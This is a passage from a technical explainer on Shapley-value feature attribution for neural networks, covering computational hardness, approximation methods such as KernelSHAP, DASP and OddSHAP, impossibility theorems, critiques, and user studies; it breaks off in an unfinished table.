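Replacing a missing word with a placeholder keeps the other words in position, but how well this works depends on how the model was trained. BERT learned to predict hidden words from texts with only about 15% of the words hidden. A Shapley calculation for a twenty-word sentence includes coalitions of two words, in which the other eighteen are placeholders, far more than in BERT's training. Many language models that generate text one word at a time were never trained with placeholders.

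The conditional approach instead uses another language model to fill the gaps. We need a model to estimate the conditional averages because hardly any long sentence occurs twice. But a good language model may restore the word we removed. Given "The film was a ___ waste of time", it will probably predict "complete" or "total", so the original word "complete" gets almost no credit. That is reasonable if we want to measure how much the word changes what a reader would expect, but it may be a mistake if we want to measure how much the network relied on the word.

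## Can Shapley values be computed for a large network?

Once we have chosen a value function, including what replaces an absent feature, every feature's Shapley value is a definite number. But calculating it directly requires the network's output for every coalition, and n features form 2ⁿ coalitions. The Parkinson's network that Ancona and colleagues studied has 18 features, which required 262,144 runs per prediction. Thirty features would require more than a billion. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which form 2⁷⁸⁴ coalitions, a number with 237 digits. The interventional version takes even more runs, because each coalition's value is an average over many rows of data.

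### Easy and hard cases

Some models have a structure that makes most of this work unnecessary. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) identifies which combinations of model and value function allow an exact calculation in polynomial time, where the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size instead of doubling with every new feature. Linear models, decision trees and sums of trees allow this with either a fixed baseline or interventional averages.

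Computing Shapley values with conditional averages over a dataset is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, which means a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists. For ensembles whose trees vote on a class, the computation is hard even with a fixed baseline. Sums of trees are easier because Shapley values are linear, so each tree's scores can be computed separately and added. This doesn't work for a majority vote because it is not a sum.

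Computing Shapley values for neural networks is hard even with a fixed baseline. The proof uses voting games, in which each party has a number of seats and a law needs a certain number of votes to pass. Deciding whether a particular party can ever turn a losing coalition into a winning one is known to be hard. A network can represent the vote by using the seats as weights. The party's Shapley value then exceeds a certain threshold exactly when the party can do this for at least one coalition. A fast method for computing Shapley values would therefore also solve the voting problem quickly.

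Shapley values are hard to compute even for shallow networks. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, note that the computation is already hard for a single sigmoid unit with binary inputs. For binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, they show that it remains hard with one hidden layer but takes polynomial time if the width, the number of units per layer, is fixed. In practice this helps only with very narrow networks, because the running time contains the factor R^W, where W is the width and R is the number of matching inputs a unit needs in order to switch on. With W = 10 and R = 50, this factor is about 10¹⁷.

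These results concern exact values in the worst case. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed percentage of the true value is also NP-hard, because it requires distinguishing a score of zero from a tiny one. Guaranteeing an estimate within a fixed amount is much easier, which is why sampling works.

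A particular network may also be easier than the worst case. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact values without evaluating each coalition separately. Its algorithm groups coalitions, such as all those that contain feature 3 but not feature 7. It passes ranges of values, rather than single numbers, through the layers to bound a feature's marginal contribution to any coalition in the group. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the group on another feature.

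We can apply a simple version of this to x1 in the two-feature network by letting x2 take any value from 0 to 1. With x1 present, the first ReLU outputs between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0.5 and 2. Without x1, the output is 0, so the Shapley value of x1 must lie between 0.5 and 2. Splitting on x2 gives contributions of exactly 1 and 1.5, each with a weight of 1/2, so the value is 1.25.

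On a digit image divided into 64 squares, the algorithm found the exact values in 34 seconds, because the output was the same for large groups of coalitions. Digit images are mostly black, so many of the squares probably matched the zero baseline and couldn't change the output. On tables of data, the algorithm found exact values for up to 25 features within ten minutes, whereas standard software that enumerates the coalitions ran out of memory with more than 20. For one dataset with 60 features, it narrowed every score to within 10% of the output in 13 seconds, but it couldn't do this for three datasets with fewer features.

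### Sampling joining orders

The simplest estimate averages a feature's marginal contributions over m randomly chosen joining orders. It is unbiased (right on average), and its typical error is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the contribution across orders. In the two-feature network, x1 contributes 1 or 1.5 with equal probability, so σ is 0.25. The typical error is 0.025 with 100 random orders, and reducing it to 0.0025 takes 10,000 orders.

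Adding the features in one complete order takes one new run of the network per feature and gives every feature a contribution. These contributions add up to the right total, so completeness holds however few orders we use. But halving the error takes four times as many runs.

### Sampling coalitions

KernelSHAP uses each run more efficiently. In a joining order, each output affects only two contributions, that of the feature that has just joined and that of the next one. KernelSHAP instead samples coalitions and fits a weighted regression to their outputs, so every output can influence every score. If the regression included all coalitions, its solution would be the Shapley values. Ancona and colleagues warn that the penalty in some versions of the regression introduces bias.

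The original method draws each coalition with a probability proportional to its regression weight, which favors very small and very large coalitions. With 101 features, it is about 25 times as likely to draw a coalition of one feature as a coalition of 50. Musco and Witter replaced this heuristic with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a data point can affect a regression. Here, a coalition's leverage score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of the same size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size.

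They proved that on the order of n log n + n/ε runs are enough, with high probability, to bring the squared error of the regression within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. The squared error of the scores is then at most εγ times the squared length of the true score vector, where γ measures how badly the best linear function fits the coalition values. Strong interactions therefore make the estimate worse.

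They tested the methods on tree models, for which exact values are available. The table gives the average squared error, relative to the squared length of the true score vector, with ten runs per feature:

| Method | Health survey (79 features) | Crime in communities (101 features) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP as described above | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| KernelSHAP with the SHAP library's optimizations | 0.0071 | 0.0231 |
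| Leverage SHAP | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |

For the crime data, the errors correspond to about 34%, 15% and 12% of the length of the score vector. Over all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that, if the outputs are bounded, the error shrinks at the usual 1/√m rate once the number of runs is on the order of n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP or n log² n for Leverage SHAP.

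Much of the optimized version's advantage comes from paired sampling, which always draws a coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing cut the error by a factor of roughly four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Any game is the sum of an even part, which has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite values for the two:

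v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2

The even part has no effect on Shapley values. In an even game, a feature's contribution when added to a set S is the opposite of its contribution when added to the set of all the other features outside S. The two contributions have the same weight, so they cancel. Paired sampling lets the regression fit the odd part separately from the even part.

In the two-feature network, the odd part is −0.75 with neither feature, 0.5 with x1, −0.5 with x2 and 0.75 with both. Whichever feature is added first, x1 contributes 1.25 and x2 contributes 0.25, so a single order gives the exact Shapley values.

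### Deep SHAP and the chain rule

Deep SHAP avoids sampling coalitions by using the chain rule to combine the Shapley values of small parts of the network. The chain rule works for slopes because a smooth function is almost linear very close to a point, and a chain of linear functions is linear. This reasoning fails for Shapley values, which compare outputs across large changes in the inputs.

With a fixed zero baseline, Deep SHAP is equivalent to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, so it gives (1, 0.5) for the two-feature network instead of (1.25, 0.25). Each step of the calculation is correct by itself. Each ReLU has a single input, so that input gets all the credit for the change in the ReLU's output. The input is a weighted sum of the features, so x1 and x2 share the credit in the ratio of their weights, 2 to 1.

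The error arises when we combine the steps. Deep SHAP evaluates the first ReLU only at inputs of −1 and 2. The input would be 1 with only x1 present and 0 with only x2 present. Deep SHAP skips these two cases, so it doesn't account for x2 alone leaving the output at zero.

### DASP

Ancona and colleagues designed Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) to account for these intermediate cases without running them one at a time. Since every coalition size has the same total weight in a Shapley value, DASP estimates a feature's average contribution for each size separately and then averages the results. For a feature i and a size k, it works as follows:

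1. Consider a random coalition of k features that does not include i, with all absent features set to zero. The total input to each unit in the first layer is then a sum of k randomly chosen terms, and DASP treats it as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) random variable. Its mean and variance follow from the weights and the feature values.
2. Pass the mean and variance through the network. Each layer has a formula that turns the mean and variance of its input into those of its output.
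3. Repeat the calculation with feature i present, which shifts the means in the first layer.
4. Subtract the first output mean from the second. The difference is the estimated contribution of i to coalitions of size k.

The variance matters because of the ReLUs. If a ReLU's input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is about 0.4, but a calculation that used only the mean would give 0.

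Covering every feature at every size takes on the order of n² runs, or about 615,000 for a digit image with 784 pixels. Using only ten evenly spaced sizes reduces this to 7,840. Each run takes about twice as much computation as a normal one, because each unit passes on two numbers instead of one.

DASP's error comes from its assumptions, so more computation does not remove it. The Gaussian distribution it assumes is only approximate, and it treats the units of a layer as independent even though they receive the same features.

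Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with other methods in three experiments:

| Task | Features | Source of the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | Exact calculation for 100 cases |
| Short patterns in DNA | 200 letters | Sampling, about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences (45 minutes) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 pixels | Sampling for 50 images, 6 million evaluations in about 4 hours |

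On the Parkinson's data, DASP was closer to the exact Shapley values than Integrated Gradients, occlusion and both versions of DeepLIFT, even when it used few coalition sizes. Sampling methods became more accurate than DASP only with many more runs. On the DNA task, a hand-picked mixture of DeepLIFT's two rules was the best of the backpropagation methods, and only DASP and the sampling methods beat it. On the digits, sampling again needed far more runs to match DASP.

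KernelSHAP did worse on the digits than sampling joining orders. Ancona and colleagues suspect that its linearity assumption caused this. KernelSHAP doesn't assume that the network is linear, since the full regression gives exact values for any game. But Musco and Witter later found that the error grows with γ, which supports a weaker version of this explanation. The three experiments used small networks, and two of the experiments relied on estimated reference values, so the results don't show how accurate DASP would be on a modern network.

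### Substitute models

Another way to save runs is to train a second model. FastSHAP, from Jethani and colleagues, trains a network on many inputs to predict their Shapley values, using KernelSHAP's regression error as the training objective. Each new explanation then takes a single run of the second network. This is useful for a bank that has to explain thousands of decisions by one model, but the predicted Shapley values for any one customer can be wrong without any sign of it.

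Other methods train a substitute for the network that applies to a single input. They run the network on a sample of coalitions, fit decision trees to the results, and calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that if trees can't represent the network's behaviour exactly, these values may never converge to the network's own, even with unlimited runs. RegressionMSR corrects for this by adding an estimate of the Shapley values of the difference between the network and the trees. This works because Shapley values are linear, so the network's values equal the trees' values plus those of the difference.

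OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, uses the trees only to find which interactions matter, and then fits a regression that includes the odd ones. They tested it on DistilBERT, which classified 14-token excerpts from film reviews, and on a vision transformer, with each photograph divided into 16 patches. With so few features they could calculate exact values for comparison. The table shows mean squared errors in units of 0.0001, with about 100 runs per feature:

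| Method | DistilBERT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random joining orders | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Trees without correction | 3.6 | 0.46 |
| Trees with correction (RegressionMSR) | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| OddSHAP | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| FFD-RD, which ignores interactions of five or more features | 16 | 5.3 |

The correction reduced the trees' error more than tenfold on DistilBERT. OddSHAP did slightly worse than RegressionMSR on these two networks, but it had the best average rank over eight tasks.

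FFD-RD was among the most accurate methods on several tree models but did worse than random joining orders on both deep networks, where large interactions evidently matter. Boetius and colleagues likewise found that TreeMSR, a recent tree-based estimator, performed erratically on neural networks, a problem that earlier tests on tree models had not revealed. Since most large comparisons rely on tree models for their exact values, they may overstate how well estimators perform on networks.

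Language models have longer inputs. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for scoring interactions does not scale past about 20 features, while a method called SPEX handles about 1,000. SPEX writes the value function as a sum of Fourier terms. Each term belongs to a group of features and equals +1 or −1, depending on whether the number of present features in the group is even or odd. If only a few of these terms have large coefficients, an algorithm can find them without trying every group. The coefficients then determine the Shapley values:

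φ_i = −2 Σ_T F(T)/|T|

The sum runs over all groups T that contain feature i and have an odd number of features, and F(T) is the coefficient of T. For the two-feature network, F is −0.625 for x1 and −0.125 for x2, which again gives 1.25 and 0.25.

*SPEX* (2025) uses these terms instead of interaction dividends because dividends amplify noise. A dividend for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 different outputs, so small errors can accumulate. The algorithm's speed depends on the assumption that few terms matter. The paper leaves a theoretical analysis of the algorithm to future work.

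### Fewer, larger players

Users can also reduce the number of features by grouping them, as with the 16 patches of the vision transformer. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) presents h-Shap, a method that groups pixels in stages. It divides an image into quadrants, calculates their Shapley values exactly with 16 runs, and then divides only the quadrants with positive scores in the same way. Finding one relevant pixel among about a million takes at most 160 runs.

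The result matches the pixels' Shapley values only under the strong assumption that the network outputs "yes" whenever at least one part of the image contains the target object. This holds for a blood smear that counts as infected if any cell is infected. If the network requires two objects in different quadrants, both quadrants receive credit at first. But the search then finds nothing inside them, because neither quadrant produces a "yes" while the rest of the image is masked.

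In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) estimated Shapley values for six models that answer questions about videos. They used random sampling and treated each whole frame and each word as one feature. Even with this grouping, the calculation took so long that they used only 50 to 60 questions from each of four datasets. The video contributed less than its equal share compared with the question and the answer options in every model except the one that received 180 frames.

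Sampling error may affect this comparison. Pollard and Wray measured a contribution by adding up the absolute values of the scores. Errors in unbiased estimates tend to cancel when the signs are kept, but absolute values cannot cancel, so noise from many unimportant frames can add up to an apparent contribution. This could have inflated the video's share most for the model with 180 frames.

### Which axioms survive

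The uniqueness theorem applies to exact Shapley values, and even a good estimator can violate the axioms when it uses only some of the coalitions. In the glove game, players 2 and 3 are interchangeable and the exact values are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Suppose that KernelSHAP, with paired sampling, draws {1} with {2, 3} and {2} with {1, 3}. If the scores have to add up to 1, the regression minimises

φ_1² + (1 − φ_1)² + 2φ_2²

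which gives (1/2, 0, 1/2). The scores satisfy completeness because the regression enforces it, but players 2 and 3 no longer receive equal scores. Drawing the remaining pair restores the exact values.

This kind of error shrinks as the sample grows, and users can estimate its size by repeating the calculation with new random samples, but the repetition takes time. On one mushroom dataset, Boetius and colleagues needed 346 seconds to run KernelSHAP 100 times, while their exact method took 25 seconds.

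Deep SHAP's error is harder to detect because its scores for the two-feature network add up to the correct 1.5, and repeating the calculation gives the same wrong scores. For the product of three features, Deep SHAP's scores depend on the order of multiplication, which violates both symmetry and implementation invariance. Biases like this may be why the two Shapley approximations that Neely and colleagues compared on language models agreed so poorly.

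Choosing a fast method therefore brings back some of the guesswork that the axioms were supposed to remove. Deep SHAP assumes that Shapley values combine like slopes, DASP assumes that a layer's units vary independently, and h-Shap assumes that a relevant region is relevant by itself. None of these assumptions follows from Shapley's axioms, and whether they are accurate enough depends on the network.

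## Do the axioms guarantee a useful explanation?

Even exact Shapley values can mislead someone who uses them to predict how a network will respond to a change. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, x1 accounts for 1.25 of the two-feature network's output of 1.5. Yet raising x1, or lowering it by up to 0.25, doesn't change the output, which stays at 1.5 as long as 2x1 + x2 is at least 2.5.

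Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues gave an even simpler example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Suppose a person's result is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population. The average result is then 0. A person with x = 1 gets 2, so x has a Shapley value of 2. This is the highest possible result, so any change to x would lower it. Yet because the Shapley value is positive and x is above average, this person might try to improve the result by raising x further.

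### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such examples exist for a large class of methods and models, whatever rule the user follows to interpret the scores.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves up or down by at most δ and the others stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, such as "it rises with the feature" and "it falls". The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it, which may involve chance. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

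- Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of answering "rises" over all the models that rise.
- Sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" over all the models that fall.

A perfect rule would have 1 for both. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rises" gives 1 and 0. The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

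The two numbers therefore add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves.

A method is "linear" here if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This is weaker than the usual linearity axiom. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as do Shapley values with a fixed baseline or interventional averages. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averages but did not prove one.

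The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values more than δ away. A single training example at such a value is enough. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this. Linear models don't, because their behaviour near the input determines their behaviour everywhere.

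Three single-feature models illustrate the proof. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Model | Output from 0 to 0.8 | Output above 0.8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 |
| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 |
| C | 3 − 2.75x | x | −2 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). A and B have the same score, but near the input A rises and B falls. Any rule that predicts this local direction from the score must therefore output "falls" with the same probability p for both. It is correct for A with probability 1 − p and for B with probability p, so its worst-case accuracies on rising and falling functions can't add up to more than 1. Conversely, A and C are identical near the input but have scores of opposite sign.

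The general proof uses the same construction for any behaviour near the input and any desired score. It keeps the model fixed inside the neighbourhood and changes its slope outside until the difference between the model's output at the input and its baseline output equals that score. For several features, it adds together one function per feature, and linearity lets each feature's score be set separately.

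Because these models have no interactions, all complete and linear methods give them the same scores. The theorem would hold even if the methods always agreed, so it does not show that disagreement between them is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way.

### Beyond the worst case

To test whether the worst case is too rare to matter, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score and the slope have different signs with probability at least one quarter. Their proof also requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result.

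For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 30.6% of the time. A user who ignored the score and always guessed that the output falls would be wrong 30.9% of the time, so the sign of the score is almost no help here in predicting whether the output rises or falls.

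Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tables of data and three collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example and shifted one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They did this for every numerical feature in the tables and for ten sampled pixels in the images. There were two tasks:

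- Recourse means finding a change that would improve someone's outcome. The task was to guess whether raising or lowering the feature gives a higher output, by checking whether the score exceeds a threshold.
- The spurious-feature task was to guess whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, by checking whether the size of the score exceeds a threshold.

The experiments used 40 thresholds for each method. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing.

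The results on tabular data are good evidence that the problem affects ordinary networks. The image results are harder to interpret, because the gradient ought to predict the effect of small changes. Changing one pixel may barely move an image classifier's output, which would leave little to predict. Smaller shifts sometimes produced no change because of rounding.

### Asking the network directly

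The theorem concerns what happens near the input, whereas a complete attribution has to account for the whole distance from the baseline. The scores for models B and C are correct as shares of f(1) − f(0), but they don't answer the user's question because they come from the models' behavior below 0.8, outside the range the user cared about.

Other calculations can detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient always does so if the neighbourhood is small enough, but in their proof the size of the neighbourhood depends on the model. For any fixed size, a network can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it, and the gradient will not show this. In the two-feature network, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, but lowering x1 to 0.5 reduces the output from 1.5 to 1.

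Running the network on changed inputs and looking at the outputs is more dependable. If there is a limit to how fast the output can change, enough random trials will almost certainly reveal any substantial effect. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that contain a watermark, and test whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output changes no faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method works only for narrow questions.

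### Sharing a total and measuring importance

Other critics doubt that rules for sharing a payoff are suitable for measuring importance. Kumar and colleagues focus their criticism on additivity, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning for an explanation. They concede that linear models need additivity, because without it every feature with any effect could get the same score.

When a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, however, the Shapley value itself splits the output equally among them, because the average output is zero unless every feature is present. With two features, the input (10, 0.1) has an output of 1, and each feature scores 0.5. Adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by only 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the scores don't show which change would have the largest effect. That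 is true for changes of a fixed size. But increasing either feature by 10% increases the output by 10%, and removing either one makes the average output zero, so the equal split isn't absurd.

Additivity is easier to defend when the payoff is a model's performance over many cases. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the scores for two pooled datasets are then the sums of the scores for each. This requirement is natural, at least if the same models are scored on both datasets.

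Verdinelli and Wasserman (*Feature Importance*, 2023) question using the axioms in statistics, where importance usually means how much a variable helps predict an outcome across a whole dataset. They see no clear reason why importance should depend on every submodel, or why it should be additive when variables interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. In the earlier regression example, income had a Shapley value of 0.35, but adding income never raised R² by that amount.

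The same objection applies to single predictions. In the two-feature network, adding x1 changes the output by either 1 or 1.5, never by its Shapley value of 1.25. That average can still be informative, but the reader has to know what was averaged.

Correlation between variables can also make Shapley values misleading. Suppose that variable A accounts for 0.6 of R², variable B independently accounts for 0.2, and we add an exact copy of A to the data. A and its copy now have Shapley values of 0.3 each, although the outcome depends on A as much as before. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion and note that it also affects LOCO, which measures the loss of fit from leaving out one variable. Here LOCO would give both A and its copy zero.

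The example also shows why Shapley values can be a poor guide to feature selection, the choice of a small set of variables for a model. A and its copy have the two highest scores, but a model using both has an R² of only 0.6, while one using A and B has 0.8. This happens because symmetry and completeness force the copies to share the 0.6 equally. Good selection requires treating the copies differently, by keeping one and dropping the other.

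Covert and colleagues found that methods that select a set of features satisfy counterparts of symmetry and the null player axiom, but apparently not of completeness or additivity. The properties that remain don't single out one method, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value isn't a reason to use it to select features.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values can give irrelevant variables a nonzero importance, which undermines their use in scientific discovery. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which a model computes x1 + x2 and ignores x3, which is correlated with x1. They use conditional averages to divide the variance of the output among the features. With a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley values of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so the ignored feature gets about half as much credit as x1. As with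 the copied feature in Janzing and colleagues' example, this results from the conditional value function, and the axioms don't prevent it.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

Marques-Silva and his colleagues base their criticism on logic. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of true-or-false inputs.

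Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a small model:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

At the input (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. If the four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only x1 fixed, 1.25 with only x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The feature x1 contributes 0.25 if it is fixed first and −0.25 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0. The feature x2 contributes 0.5 if it is fixed first and 0 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

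A fixed baseline of (0, 0) doesn't solve the problem, because x1 then scores 0.5 and x2 scores 1. Létoffé and colleagues also give continuous models with the same fault, so the fault doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

A defender can reply that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that it is hard to see any meaning for the scores that would not mislead people. It also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

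But x2 does influence this model, since it changes the output by 2 whenever x1 is 0. The example doesn't violate the null player axiom, which covers only features that make no difference to any coalition. The score of x1 is zero because two opposite contributions cancel. The critics are right, however, that most readers would take a zero to mean that x1 played no part, which would be badly wrong.

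*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the fault lies in the coalitions. In a game any group of players may cooperate, but an explanation should perhaps ignore some sets of features. The group later proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the example, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. A feature now scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The method also works when the outputs are labels with no numerical value, such as "cat" and "dog".

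The repair has two drawbacks. The scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For numerical outputs, someone has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. Suppose each feature of the two-feature network can take any value from 0 to 1. If we tolerate a change of 0.1 at the input (1, 1), only both features together guarantee the output, and each scores 0.5. If we tolerate a change of 0.5, x1 alone is enough and the scores become (1, 0).

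For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long, so the group's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. If a feature's value occurs in no other row of the sample, fixing that feature appears to guarantee the prediction. If every feature's value is unique in this way, all the features get the same score, as with the conditional averages that Sundararajan and Najmi criticized.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the top positions the most weight. The average similarity was below 0.55 on nine of the datasets and close to zero on handwritten digits. They argue that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The comparison doesn't justify that, because it shows only that two different quantities rank features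 differently. Reassessment does seem necessary where a publication treated a low SHAP score as proof that a feature didn't matter.

### Do the scores help people?

Kumar and colleagues also compare Shapley values with social scientists' findings about explanations. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they cite a few causes instead of all of them. A Shapley explanation contrasts the output with its average or baseline value, but the average may be something nobody would expect, such as 0.3 for a model that outputs only 0 or 1.

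Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle that grows long wings if it is warm and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing credit among all three causes. But for a beetle with both mutations, the example is equivalent to the glove game, with the temperature as the only left glove. The Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so it also ranks the temperature first. The objection is stronger for a beetle with only one mutation, because the temperature and that mutation then get 1/2 each.

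Early user studies of SHAP were discouraging. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A 2019 study by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

The 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, is larger and better controlled. Its 37 participants reviewed cases from five datasets, including real financial transactions. Each participant saw a model's risk score and decided whether the case was risky. The researchers randomly varied whether an explanation appeared and which of the eight versions of the Shapley value it used, but kept the layout the same. They estimated the effect of each version, allowing for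 differences between participants and cases.

The table gives the odds of a correct decision and of a higher confidence rating, each divided by the odds without an explanation. A value of 1 means no difference.

| How absent features get their values | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Baseline of average values | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Any possible value, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 |
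| Random row (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Matching rows (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Altered input with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Rows with selected outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 |

None of the effects on accuracy was statistically reliable, but the estimates are imprecise. For the conditional version, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of a correct decision to an increase of over 40%, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Explanations didn't save much time either, and the typical review took about 16% longer with a baseline of zero.

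Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a reason for concern, but it isn't direct evidence that participants followed wrong scores more often. The study also tested only explanations from the Shapley family, so it doesn't show that another kind would have worked better.

The researchers also checked whether common technical measures, including deletion tests, predict which explanations people find clear or reassuring. None was positively associated with clarity or reassurance. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although many designers assume they are easier to use.

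### Starting from the question

Critics and defenders of Shapley values largely agree that users should first decide what they want to know. For the two-feature network at (1, 1), several reasonable questions have different answers:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would lowering x1 slightly change the output? | Run the network with slightly lower values of x1 | Not until x1 falls below 0.75 |
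| What if x1 were at its baseline of 0? | Run the network once | The output falls from 1.5 to 0 |
| Does x1 guarantee the output? | Try x2 at values from 0 to 1 | Only to within 0.5 |
| How can we divide the difference from the baseline? | Shapley value | 1.25 to x1 and 0.25 to x2 |

Il Idrissi and colleagues propose a procedure for users who want to divide something, as in the last row. Users first choose the quantity to divide, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's outputs. They then choose a value function that equals this quantity for the full coalition, and finally a rule for sharing it. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider completeness the only Shapley axiom that matters much for explaining models, because it ties the scores to the chosen quantity. But completeness is also one of the two properties behind the impossibility theorem, so the procedure doesn't suit users who want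 to predict the effect of a small change.

If completeness is enough, we can use other sharing rules, such as the proportional marginal effect, which divides the total in proportion to what is lost when features are removed, instead of sharing each interaction equally. In the example with x1 + x2, nothing is lost when the ignored feature is removed, so its score is 0 and the other two features get 0.5 each, however strong the correlation. But this rule is not additive, so users can no longer explain a sum of models by adding up the explanations of its parts.

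Users can also report the interaction dividends as they are, which avoids deciding which feature gets the last 0.5. In Létoffé and colleagues' example, with averages over the four inputs, the dividends are 0.25 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and −0.5 for the pair. They show that x1's Shapley value is zero because its own 0.25 cancels with its half of the pair's −0.5. The drawback is the number of scores, since ten features have 1,023 dividends. Interaction scores also don't avoid the impossibility theorem, because the models in its proof have no interactions.

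Whatever method they choose, researchers can at least state their assumptions. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items in three groups:

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
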